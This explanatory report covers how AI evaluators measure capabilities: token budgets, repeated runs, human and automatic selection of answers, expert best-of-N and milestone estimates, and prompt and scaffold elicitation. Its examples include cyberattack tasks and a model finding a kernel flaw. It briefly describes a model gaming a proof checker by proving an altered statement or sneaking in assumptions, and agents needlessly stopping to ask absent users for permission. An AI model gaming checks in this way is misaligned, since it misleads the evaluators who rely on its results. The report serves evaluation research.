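A tester with 10 million tokens can spend them on one long run or on ten runs of 1 million each. A long run can finish a task that takes many steps, while separate runs offer fresh starts if the first approach was wrong. McFadyen and colleagues compared pass@1 for one run of the full budget with pass@10 for ten runs of a tenth each:

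| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Total at which ten short runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |

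On the two question-answering benchmarks, ten short runs did much better than the single run and overtook it at a small total budget. On the other three, which involve using tools over many steps, the short runs pulled ahead only slightly, and only near the top of the range of budgets tested. The difference on FrontierMath is two of the 72 combinations of model and problem.

Repeated runs help when success depends on luck, but not when every run ends too early. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, offers an explanation for agent tasks, which is that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. If breaking into a server takes about 5 million tokens, nearly all runs that stop at 1 million will fail, and ten such runs are hardly more likely to produce a success than one.

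The comparison gives both sides the same token budget, but they don't necessarily use the same amount of computing. On Humanity's Last Exam, fewer than 5% of runs used up their tokens, and most of the others stopped because the model had found the answer or was repeating itself. The single run therefore often left tokens unspent that ten fresh runs could use, which favours the short runs. A second weakness works against the short runs. McFadyen and colleagues counted what the long runs had achieved by a tenth of the budget instead of making separate short runs. METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI agents, cautions that the two are equivalent only if the agent would have behaved the same way with a smaller budget. An agent told it has little time may skip a long search and try the most likely password first. METR recommends telling agents their budget, though it does not know how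 much difference this makes.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into short runs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. The trend is uncertain because it is based on only six models, but it suggests that newer models can make better use of a long run. An evaluator who relies on many short runs may underestimate the newest models most.

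At still larger budgets, fresh starts become valuable again. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens per run on 14 open-ended tasks, such as packing shapes or speeding up a program. The agents could see a score for each submission. To compare progress across tasks, Liu and colleagues used Elo ratings, best known from chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If ten independent attempts compete against one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the group of ten wins with odds of ten to one. The benchmark for independent attempts is therefore a gain of 400 points for every tenfold increase in their number, on any task.

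Several agents at first gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing a run was better than starting again. At the largest budgets, all four agents gained less. For one agent on a packing task, the change came at about 38 million tokens. With 100 million tokens in total, three runs led one long run by 264 points, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, and led ten short runs by 355 points, or about 89%. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to an approach and then mostly refines it, so extra tokens rarely lead it to a better one. The point at which to start again varied between tasks, and they could not predict it without measuring the whole curve.

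Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give an approximate formula for the choice. If the scores of single runs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score of N runs is about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Doubling the length of each run halves N, so it helps only if the mean rises by more than the second term falls. For a data classification task, the calculated threshold was a rise of about 3.4 points, but extending the runs from 6 hours to 12 raised the mean only from 52.0 to 52.7.

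Agents got better results when they worked in teams of ten that shared notes. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, including one that required exploiting flaws in a web browser. A scorer checked every attempt, so the result may not carry over to tasks without one. The ten team runs used as many agents, working for as long, as the 100 single runs, so the number of runs can be a poor measure of effort.

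### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI found that around 8% of its capture-the-flag tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. AISI's earlier study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. This steady rise resembles the growth of pass@k over a large collection of tasks. Each task needs roughly a certain number of tokens, so each increase in the budget makes another group of tasks solvable.

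Tasks that take people longer tend to need more tokens. AISI compared the time skilled humans need for 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. The relationship was roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. If the exponent describes how tokens grow with human time, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore stops the agent partway through long tasks while barely affecting short ones.

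The simulated network attack "The Last Ones" takes a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Every model would have had a success rate of zero in an evaluation capped at 10 million. With budgets of up to 100 million, a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The network had no active defenders, and the agent started with access to it, so these results do not show that the models could attack a well-defended company.

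A token cap also lowers a model's time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks it completes at a set success rate (80% for AISI). When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the best models on its capture-the-flag tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. When AISI described these tasks earlier in 2026, the longest took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon would be longer than any task in the set. Human time also only loosely predicts how many tokens a particular model needs. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens.

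### How a cap changes the measured pace of progress

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon under the 2.5-million-token cap had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the year before its July study, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every four months under the lower cap, for example, it would double every two and a half months under the higher one.

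Newer models gain more from extra tokens. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues separated progress into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of tokens a successful run needs.

Reach grew on all six benchmarks. Between the oldest and the newest model, the chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 49 percentage points on the capture-the-flag tasks and 63 on FrontierMath, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench, and efficiency improved on four of the six. On the capture-the-flag tasks that all models could solve, the newest model needed about 40% as many tokens as the oldest. However, AISI reports that newer models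 do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

A low token cap shows gains in efficiency, because tasks that used to take too many tokens now fit within the budget. It hides gains in reach when the newly solvable tasks are long. Much of the recent progress came from reach, so a low cap understates how fast the models are improving. Reach also leaves out rare successes, which still matter for misuse.

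AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap to compare models over time, because without it the best models solve so many of the tasks that their time horizon can't be calculated. AISI acknowledges that the capped results understate what the models can do, so it also tests models with much larger budgets.

Evaluators can sometimes compare models using fewer tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart from 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. Their full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Short runs may show that a model is better than the last one, but not whether it can now complete a long attack.

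### How much work is enough

Researchers at METR think the problem extends well beyond cybersecurity. In the blog post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr argues that evaluators should give AI systems "adequate labor", which means letting a model spend tokens until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a human would on the same task.

The argument began with RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine learning research problems. The researchers expected the early models they tested, such as o1-preview, to plateau quickly, but the best score kept rising as they added attempts. Scores within a single attempt did typically level off. But because the agents could see their scores, a scaffold could make several short attempts in sequence and keep the best, which would turn repeated runs into retries within one run.

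The post gives three more examples. PostTrainBench allows agents ten hours to improve a small language model, but some stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher. On PaperBench, where the task is to replicate research papers, humans scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. WeirdML's machine-learning problems would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labour, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run.

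The claim that scores on these three benchmarks would rise with larger budgets is a prediction, because the post reports no new runs with them. On PostTrainBench, agents already leave much of their time unused, so a larger allowance would help only if the scaffold made them continue or start again. The correlation between longer runs and higher scores may also arise because better agents work longer. More tokens do not always raise scores, as HealthBench shows. Where they do, the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that one agent that keeps working alone eventually gains less than fresh starts would.

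METR says in the post that it does not know the limits of token scaling. It expects the most benefit in large projects that divide into parts, and in experiments that reward trying many options that each take few resources. AISI similarly finds the strongest gains where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, but has not established how far this pattern extends.

Published scores often come with too little information to tell whether the token budget was adequate. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported results on the benchmarks in their study, and found that 42 gave no token limit and 28 did not state how many submissions a run allowed. Evaluators who record the whole curve of score against tokens used can check whether it is still rising at the end. METR considers a score at one fixed budget sufficient for most purposes if the curve levels off early. If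 it does not, the score is only a lower bound for that set-up. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

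## Human selection: choosing among finished answers and steering each step

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among k runs. Anyone can test a password, but picking the one sound plan for a laboratory experiment out of fifty takes judgment. A person can supply that judgment by choosing among the finished answers. In long tasks, a person can also choose the model's next move from several candidates during a run.

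### Coverage and selection

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) separates coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from precision, how often a selection method finds the correct samples. With a reliable automatic check, every problem that has a correct sample counts as solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of repairs to real software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one sample each and 56% with 250, because the software's own tests identified the repairs that worked.

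Mathematical word problems come with no such tests. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, answer 128 of them 10,000 times each. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried three ways of choosing one answer without using the answer key. The first took the most common answer, the second took the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and the third took a vote weighted by those ratings. The method that improved most got 40.50% of the problems right with 100 samples and 41.41% with 10,000. With 10,000 samples, almost every problem had at least one correct answer to choose from, but selection failed to pick one for more than half of the problems.

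The models are old, but majority voting would level off with newer ones too. If a model gives the correct answer to a problem in 30% of samples, one particular wrong answer in 40%, and various other answers in the rest, its pass@10 is 97%. But a majority vote over many samples will choose the wrong answer, and drawing more samples makes this more certain. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of majority voting approaches a fixed limit, which depends only on how the model's answers are distributed. Ignoring ties, the limit is the share of problems on which the correct answer is the model's most common one. Weighting the votes with a reward model raises the limit if correct solutions get higher scores on average, but does not remove it.

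An imperfect checker has a similar weakness when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model succeeds once in fifty runs, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts all 20 correct ones and 98 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted answers are correct. With 10,000 answers, the share is still 17%. To raise it to 90%, the checker would have to accept no more than about one wrong answer in 440.

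A careful reader might do better than these methods. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's solutions to school-level problems, all with correct final answers, and found the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them, even on problems the model rarely got right. The steps therefore contain evidence that is lost when votes are counted only on final answers. But because they read no solutions with wrong answers, their result does not show how easily a reader would catch the errors in those.

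Newer models can do some of this reading. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a language model choose among the submissions in a run. On some benchmarks, this recovered much of the score lost by counting only the first or last submission.

In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) measured how far an agent's own checks fall short of perfect selection. The agents handled simulated customer-service requests or operated everyday apps. Before starting, the agent's underlying model read the public rules, such as an airline's refund policy, and wrote instructions for one to three judges without seeing any correct results. The same model then acted as the judges, reading each attempt and the resulting state of the databases. If an attempt failed, the agent tried once more with feedback, and a fixed rule based on the judges'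 scores decided which attempt to submit.

Always submitting the better attempt would have raised the success rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points across nine combinations of model and task set, in single runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The largest gain would have been 18.4 points, for Opus 4.8 on telecom support, where the judges on average gave failed attempts slightly higher scores than successful ones. In a separate set of GPT-5.5 runs, Asgari and colleagues first calibrated the judges on ten graded practice tasks per task set, and the possible gains were between 0.3 and 4.6 points.

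Even the smaller gaps are notable, because the agent never had more than two attempts to choose from. The gaps also leave out some judging errors, because when the judges wrongly passed a failed first attempt, the agent made no second one and there was no better attempt to miss. The calibrated judges had false-positive rates of 13% to 53%, depending on the task set. Judges without calibration tended to err by rejecting successful attempts. On the airline tasks they passed only 6%, although the agent had completed about two-thirds correctly. That strictness led to extra attempts but rarely let a failure through.

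### Tasks that check themselves

Evaluators can use a captured flag, a formal proof or a passing test to count successes without reading the answers, but these are not equally reliable. The flag is the simplest case, because an agent that submits the hidden text has almost certainly broken into the system.

Software tests are weaker evidence, since they only cover the cases that someone thought of, and some are faulty. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same program. They also found that for 35 of 122 problems in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct, in some cases because they accepted only one of several right outputs. With thousands of samples, a model may pass such a test because one sample happens to produce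 the expected output. Answer keys also contain mistakes. On a set of 128 school-level problems, the larger Llama model matched the key at least once in 10,000 attempts for every problem except one, and the key for that problem was wrong.

A program checks every step of a formal proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to test models on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none.

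GPT-6 Astra then made further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, it resolved five conjectures. Of these, it resolved one in all six attempts, another in all four, and two in only one of three attempts each. It also made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures without resolving any, and nobody had to read those attempts to know that they had failed.

A checker like this needs safeguards because a model may pass it without doing the task. The model could prove a slightly different statement, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or add the conclusion as an assumption. The checking program that Adamczewski and Bloom use compares the statement and all its definitions with a trusted copy, rejects extra assumptions, and rechecks the whole proof in an isolated environment.

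People still did a lot of work, mostly before the runs. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected the conjectures and reviewed 18 formal statements that software had translated from ordinary mathematics. This work is needed only once per conjecture, however many models attempt it. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, instead accepts proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. In its second round, 30 expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this refereeing must be repeated for every new system. Under their own approach, a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, so the scores may be well below the models' mathematical ability.

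### One hundred searches for a software flaw

When answers can't be checked automatically, someone has to read the wrong ones too, and published accounts seldom include how many there were. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Two accounts, one from software security and one from mathematics, do include the number of wrong answers.

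In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) looked for flaws in the part of the Linux operating system that shares files over a network. Heelan had already found one by hand. It was a "use-after-free", in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, and an attacker can sometimes exploit such a flaw to take control of the machine. To test whether OpenAI's o3 could find it too, Heelan gave the model about 3,300 lines of code and a short description of the system. He told it in the prompt to look for this kind of flaw and to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model had no tools and could only read the code.

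Out of 100 runs, 8 found the flaw, 66 concluded that there was none, and 28 reported something that was not a flaw. (These figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off.) By the standard estimator, pass@10 is about 58%. Ten runs would produce three or four reports of a flaw on average, but fewer than one in four reports was correct. A user who could not tell correct reports from false ones would probably pursue a false one first.

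Heelan then ran o3 another 100 times on a larger body of code, about 12,000 lines. Only one run found the known flaw. But in the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a similar, new flaw in the code that logs a user off. An automatic grader that compared each report with the known flaw would have marked this one as a false alarm. It took a reader who knew the code to see that the report was right. Heelan put the experiment's signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

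Reading the new report also showed Heelan that the proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate, because two connections can share one session. Some of o3's earlier reports had taken this into account, but Heelan was not sure of having the diligence to find it among so many false alarms. Even an expert's selection can therefore fail if there is enough bad output to search through.

In a reply to a reader, Heelan wrote that a model could produce 99% nonsense without harm if some mechanism verified the results. For software flaws, an agent with access to a test machine can do this by writing a program that should trigger the suspected flaw, running it, and discarding the report if nothing happens. Much stronger models have since replaced o3, and giving them a test machine during an evaluation would leave far fewer false alarms for a person to read. Without a test machine, the number of runs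 that found the flaw is a poor measure of how useful the model would be to someone less expert than Heelan.

### Seven hundred open problems

In one week of December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia, built on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how they sifted the answers:

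| Stage | Who or what checked | Answers left |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | – | 700 |
| Automatic screening | Aletheia's own verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary language | 212 |
| Quick human reading | Mathematicians, most of them not experts in the problem's field | 27 |
| Close review | Experts in the field, who consulted outsiders on novelty | 13 |

Of the 212 answers that passed the automatic screening, Feng and colleagues could grade 200 definitively. They found fundamental errors in 137 of these (68.5%) and judged 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 did not solve the problem that Erdős had meant to pose. Sometimes the wording on the website or in Erdős's own paper was faulty and made the problem too easy. More often, Aletheia had interpreted a technical term in a valid but unintended way. The remaining 13 answers, 6.5% of the 200, solved the intended problem.

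Only five of the 13 appeared to be new, and three of those solved only one part of a problem. For five others, Aletheia had found a published solution, and for the remaining three it had produced a solution that people later found in the literature. One of those three problems was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts thought that none of the five new results was enough for a research paper by itself.

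The longest and hardest step was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it answered the intended question, which took longer than checking the mathematics. This investigation reduced the count of new results from nine to five. Feng and colleagues note that formal verification would not have helped, since a proof checker can confirm a proof of a badly worded or long-solved problem. Adamczewski and Bloom reduce this difficulty by choosing well-known problems and reviewing their formal statements in advance. Even so, experts will need time to understand the proofs that Lean has accepted and to judge how much of them is new.

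The figure of 13 out of 700 is not Aletheia's success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects that the 13 include solutions found in the literature, and that the 700 are problems labeled "open", not problems confirmed to be open. Screening may also have discarded correct solutions at either of two stages. The verifier rejected 488 answers, and the team, which did not have enough experts to evaluate the answers to all 700 problems, accepted less reliable judgments in the quick human reading to save time. The study therefore gives a lower bound on what Aletheia produced, and its coverage remains unknown.

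Without the experts, the automatic screening would have left 212 answers, of which about one in sixteen correctly answered the intended question. Models have improved greatly since then, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe AI solutions to three famous Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, as a watershed. A better model leaves fewer wrong answers to reject. But Feng and colleagues had specialists at several universities to reject them, and a novice choosing among laboratory plans would not have that help.

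### Steering each step: expert best-of-N

Choosing among finished answers helps only if at least one is correct. If an agent completes a task once in 10,000 runs, evaluators need about 10,000 runs on average to see one success. An expert who picks good steps along the way can help the agent finish the task much sooner. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed using such help to estimate how often the agent would succeed without it.

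*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests this method, called expert best-of-N. At each step, the software samples N possible continuations from the model and sorts them by the probability the model assigns to each, highest first. An expert reads down the list and takes the first continuation that seems likely to make progress. The agent carries it out, and the procedure repeats until the task is complete.

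The method then charges for the help. If the expert takes the continuation at position i, the charge is

log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The number of bits counted for choosing the continuation at position i corresponds to a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These probabilities add up to 1 over all positions, so together they are a guess, fixed in advance, about where the first useful continuation will be. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of the probabilities at each step.

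Suppose an agent needs three steps to get into the practice server, and the expert takes the continuations at positions 1, 3 and 2. The estimate is

1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144

or about 0.7%. In bits, the expert's help comes to 1 + 3.6 + 2.6, or about 7.2.

### Why the estimates come out too low

The probability for a step cannot exceed 1/2, even if every continuation on the list is good. In that case the expert's choice makes no difference to the outcome, but the method still halves the estimate. After ten easy steps the estimate is at most 1/1024, even though the agent would complete the task almost every time on its own.

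Højmark and colleagues trace the error to a standard technique for estimating rare events, importance sampling. Instead of waiting for a rare event, one samples from an altered distribution q in which it is common, and corrects for the alteration by multiplying each result by a weight:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x under the original distribution (the model acting alone), and q(x) is its probability when the expert selects. Weighting each outcome by p(x)/q(x) makes the average correct. Expert best-of-N instead uses the weights 1/(i(i + 1)), which have no fixed relation to p(x)/q(x).

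Suppose a share s of the model's continuations at some step is useful, and the expert picks among the useful ones with the same relative probabilities as the model. Each useful continuation is then 1/s times as likely as it would be without the expert, so the correct weight is s. The weight is 1 if all continuations are useful and 0.3 if three in ten are.

The formula's error is larger on easier steps. If the continuations came in random order and the list were long enough, 1/(i(i + 1)) would average 0.0096 at a step where one continuation in a hundred is useful, which is nearly right. It would average 0.083 where one in ten is useful, 0.31 where half are, and 0.5 where all are. The method is therefore least accurate on long tasks with many routine steps, such as listing the files in a folder or opening one of them. Agents' tasks contain many such steps.

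For the same reason, the total in bits is not a good measure of how much help the agent needed. Ten trivial steps add 10 bits. A single hard step where the expert had to read down to the 31st continuation also adds about 10 bits, though the agent would have been unlikely to get past that step alone.

Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten tasks whose true success rates they had measured with complete runs. The estimates were consistently too low and had little correlation with the true rates. The easiest task only required the agent to keep doubling a number and submit each result. The agent completed it 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%. If the task had been an attack on a server, a developer relying on this estimate might have omitted safeguards against something the model did almost every time.

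The procedure also takes a lot of expert time, because an expert has to read several continuations at every step, and another expert might choose differently. If the agent reaches the end, the model proposed at least one good enough continuation among its N at every step, and a user with the expert's judgment could have made the same choices. Success is therefore evidence about what a skilled person can achieve with the model, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed alone.

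The same researchers tried a correction that approximates the proper weight. At each step, the expert counts how many of ten continuations would make progress, uses that share as the step's probability, and continues from the best one. On the doubling task this gave 98%, close to the true 96%. On a task about the volume of a refrigerant it gave only 24%, although the agent reached the right answer in 91% of complete runs. The correction assumes that the agent never recovers from a continuation the expert considers useless, so the estimate is too low when the agent often recovers. Continuing from the best option can also make the estimate too high, because an average one might have made the later steps harder.

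### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues meant expert best-of-N as a fallback for tasks on which a less laborious technique, the milestone method, had produced no success. This technique divides a task into stages and measures the success rate at each one. On the practice server the stages might be finding the configuration file, extracting the password and logging in. Evaluators start the agent at each stage as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and they multiply the results:

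P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 after stage 1) × P(stage 3 after stage 2)

If an agent gets through each of two stages one time in twenty, it completes the task once in 400 runs. With 100 complete runs, evaluators have a 78% chance of seeing no successes. Trying each stage 100 times takes about as much work, because each try covers only part of the task, and evaluators can expect about five successes per stage. The variance of the estimate is then about a tenth of that from complete runs. Højmark and colleagues show that dividing a task this way almost always reduces the variance.

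The later stages must start from either a human-written solution to the earlier stages or the work of a run that completed them. This choice can greatly change the estimate. For one task with a true success rate of 1%, the estimate was 0.1% when the second stage started from the model's own, rather poor work, and 4.3% when it started from a human solution. The higher estimate partly reflected the human's skill.

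A larger problem is that the formula counts only successes in which the agent completes every stage in the order the evaluators set. If an agent gets into the practice server through a flaw in the login page, without ever looking for a password, the estimate leaves out that success.

Højmark and colleagues tested how much this matters on the same ten tasks, four of them adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They had chosen tasks in which each stage depends on the one before, which favours the method. GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted each task 100 times from start to finish and each stage 100 times. At first, they counted a complete run as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate result correctly and in order. The true rate then fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When they counted any run with a correct final answer as a success,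 the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low. In a scavenger hunt through a series of folders, for example, the estimate was 39% and the true rate was 79%.

An attacker cares only about the final result, so grading by final answer is more relevant. A milestone estimate measures the success rate along one route, so apart from errors due to the starting point, it is a lower bound on the total success rate. It may be close to the true rate for a task that allows only one sequence of steps, such as downloading a program, creating an account with it and generating an address. But an agent can repair several faults in a large body of code in almost any order, so a single prescribed sequence covers only a small part of the ways to succeed.

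Across both ways of grading, the true success rates on the ten tasks ranged from 1% to 96%, well above the rates Phuong and colleagues designed their methods for. The experiment therefore does not show how large the errors become when success is very rare. Checking an estimate of one in a million would take millions of complete runs. The upper limit of 1/2 per step and the exclusion of other routes apply at any success rate.

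As a replacement, Højmark and colleagues suggest adapting methods from research on rare events, such as weighted ensemble sampling, which was developed to simulate how proteins bind to each other. The method would start with many copies of an AI agent, all with equal weight. When a copy makes progress, the software splits it into several and divides its weight among them. It merges copies that are stuck and adds their weights. The estimated success rate is the total weight of the copies that complete the task. For example, if a copy with a weight of 1/100 finds the configuration file, splits into ten, and one of the ten logs in, that success adds 1/1,000 to the estimate.

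An expert could still judge which copies are making progress. These judgments would only determine where the computing goes, so a poor one would make the estimate noisier but not too low on average. Evaluators would need to save and duplicate the whole environment mid-run, which is practical for a simulated server but not for a task that involves live websites or real people.

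## Refining prompts and scaffolds before the test

Before the runs that count, evaluators usually spend days or weeks getting the model to work properly. On a practice server, they might reword the instructions, repair a tool that cuts off long error messages, give the agent a place to keep notes, and try two versions of the model to see which does better. The published success rate comes from the runs after this work, and reports seldom record how many prompts the evaluators tried or how many hours they worked. There is also little general guidance. In its best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves agent scaffold design to other texts.

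### How much a scaffold can change the result

Refining prompts and scaffolds can matter as much as the choice of model. AISI cites research estimating that elicitation improves performance about as much as training a model with five to twenty times as much compute. In a 2026 analysis, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues measured the effect of scaffolds using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models on tests of programming, research and web browsing. The leaderboard typically runs a model with a general-purpose scaffold and with one made for the particular test. In the strongest cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Better models and methods cut the cost of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so the switch was worth roughly two years of progress. After adjusting for cost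 and for differences between benchmarks, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did.

The gains varied across benchmarks and models. On one set of scientific tasks, the specialised scaffold consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, a different specialised scaffold helped some models and made others worse. On most benchmarks, the ranking of the models changed substantially with the scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues caution that they mostly compared the specialised scaffolds with a single general one, and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted, meaning so closely adapted to their own benchmarks that the gains would not carry over to other tasks.

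METR found almost no effect when it compared scaffolds that already worked well. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two coding scaffolds, made by Anthropic and OpenAI, with METR's own two. A later forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026), nevertheless complains that METR does not test models in Claude Code and Codex. METR's scaffolds are ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again, and Triframe, in which several copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before each step. METR estimated time horizons at a 50% success rate and recalculated them from many random resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically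 significant. Both commercial scaffolds are built for working with a person, and GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user.

Refinement therefore seems to help most when the first set-up suits the model badly, and much less once the model has a scaffold it can use.

### The best of twenty prompts

Choosing among prompts also creates an error that has nothing to do with the model. Suppose evaluators write 20 prompts, each with a true success rate of 30%, and score each one on 100 tasks. The standard error of a single score is

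√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 4.6 points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring prompt will score about 8.6 points above its true success rate. The evaluators would report a success rate of 38% or 39% for a prompt that is no better than the other 19.

This calculation assumes that the errors in the 20 prompts' scores are independent, as if each prompt were tested on its own random selection of tasks. In practice, evaluators try all the prompts on the same 100 tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which gives no prompt an advantage. Only luck that differs between prompts can make one wrongly appear better than the others. Suppose that with any of the prompts, the model always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves 60, and solves each of the remaining 20 half the time. The average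 score is still 30%, but the prompts' scores can differ only on those last 20 tasks. The standard error from luck falls to 2.2 points, and the highest-scoring prompt appears about 4 points better than it is.

Evaluators can remove the error by trying all the prompts on a development set, then running only the winner on a held-out test set of different tasks. Luck on the development set does not carry over, so the winner's expected score on the test set is its true 30%. Running the winner again on the development tasks would not be enough, because the prompt may happen to suit those tasks. If the evaluators revise the prompt after seeing the test score and test again on the same tasks, they are using the test set as a second development set.

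Prompts usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If the true success rates and the noise each have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the best of 20 independently scored prompts will appear about 12 points above average, and about half of that lead will remain on the test set.

### METR's elicitation guidelines

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for elicitation that rely on this division. Beth Barnes of METR explained the idea in a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). A benchmark is usually just a dataset, whereas METR wants a protocol in which evaluators fix failures that have little to do with ability before they run the test set. The resulting score should reflect what a moderate amount of further elicitation could bring out, even though the evaluators have not done all of that work.

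They begin by fine-tuning the model (training it further) to follow instructions and use tools, giving it the best scaffold available, and picking the version that performs best. Then they read the failed runs on the development set and sort the failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example on the practice server | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent stops to ask an absent user for permission | Fix it | Fix every case |
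| Real | The agent misunderstands how the server encrypts passwords | Try to fix it | Let the failure stand |
| Trade-off | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or decide to treat it as spurious | Let it stand, unless they decided to treat it as spurious |

A failure is spurious if an easy fix would work on nearly all tasks. An attentive person without expert knowledge could spot and correct it, and it tends to recur in the same form. Bugs in the scaffold, the task or the scoring are always spurious. So are gaps in general knowledge, such as today's date or how a tool works, because one paragraph added to every prompt would fill them. If the agent needs a hint that applies only to one task, METR counts the failure as real. A failure is a trade-off if an easy fix for one task may do harm on others. For example, an agent told to check its work less may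 start to submit wrong answers.

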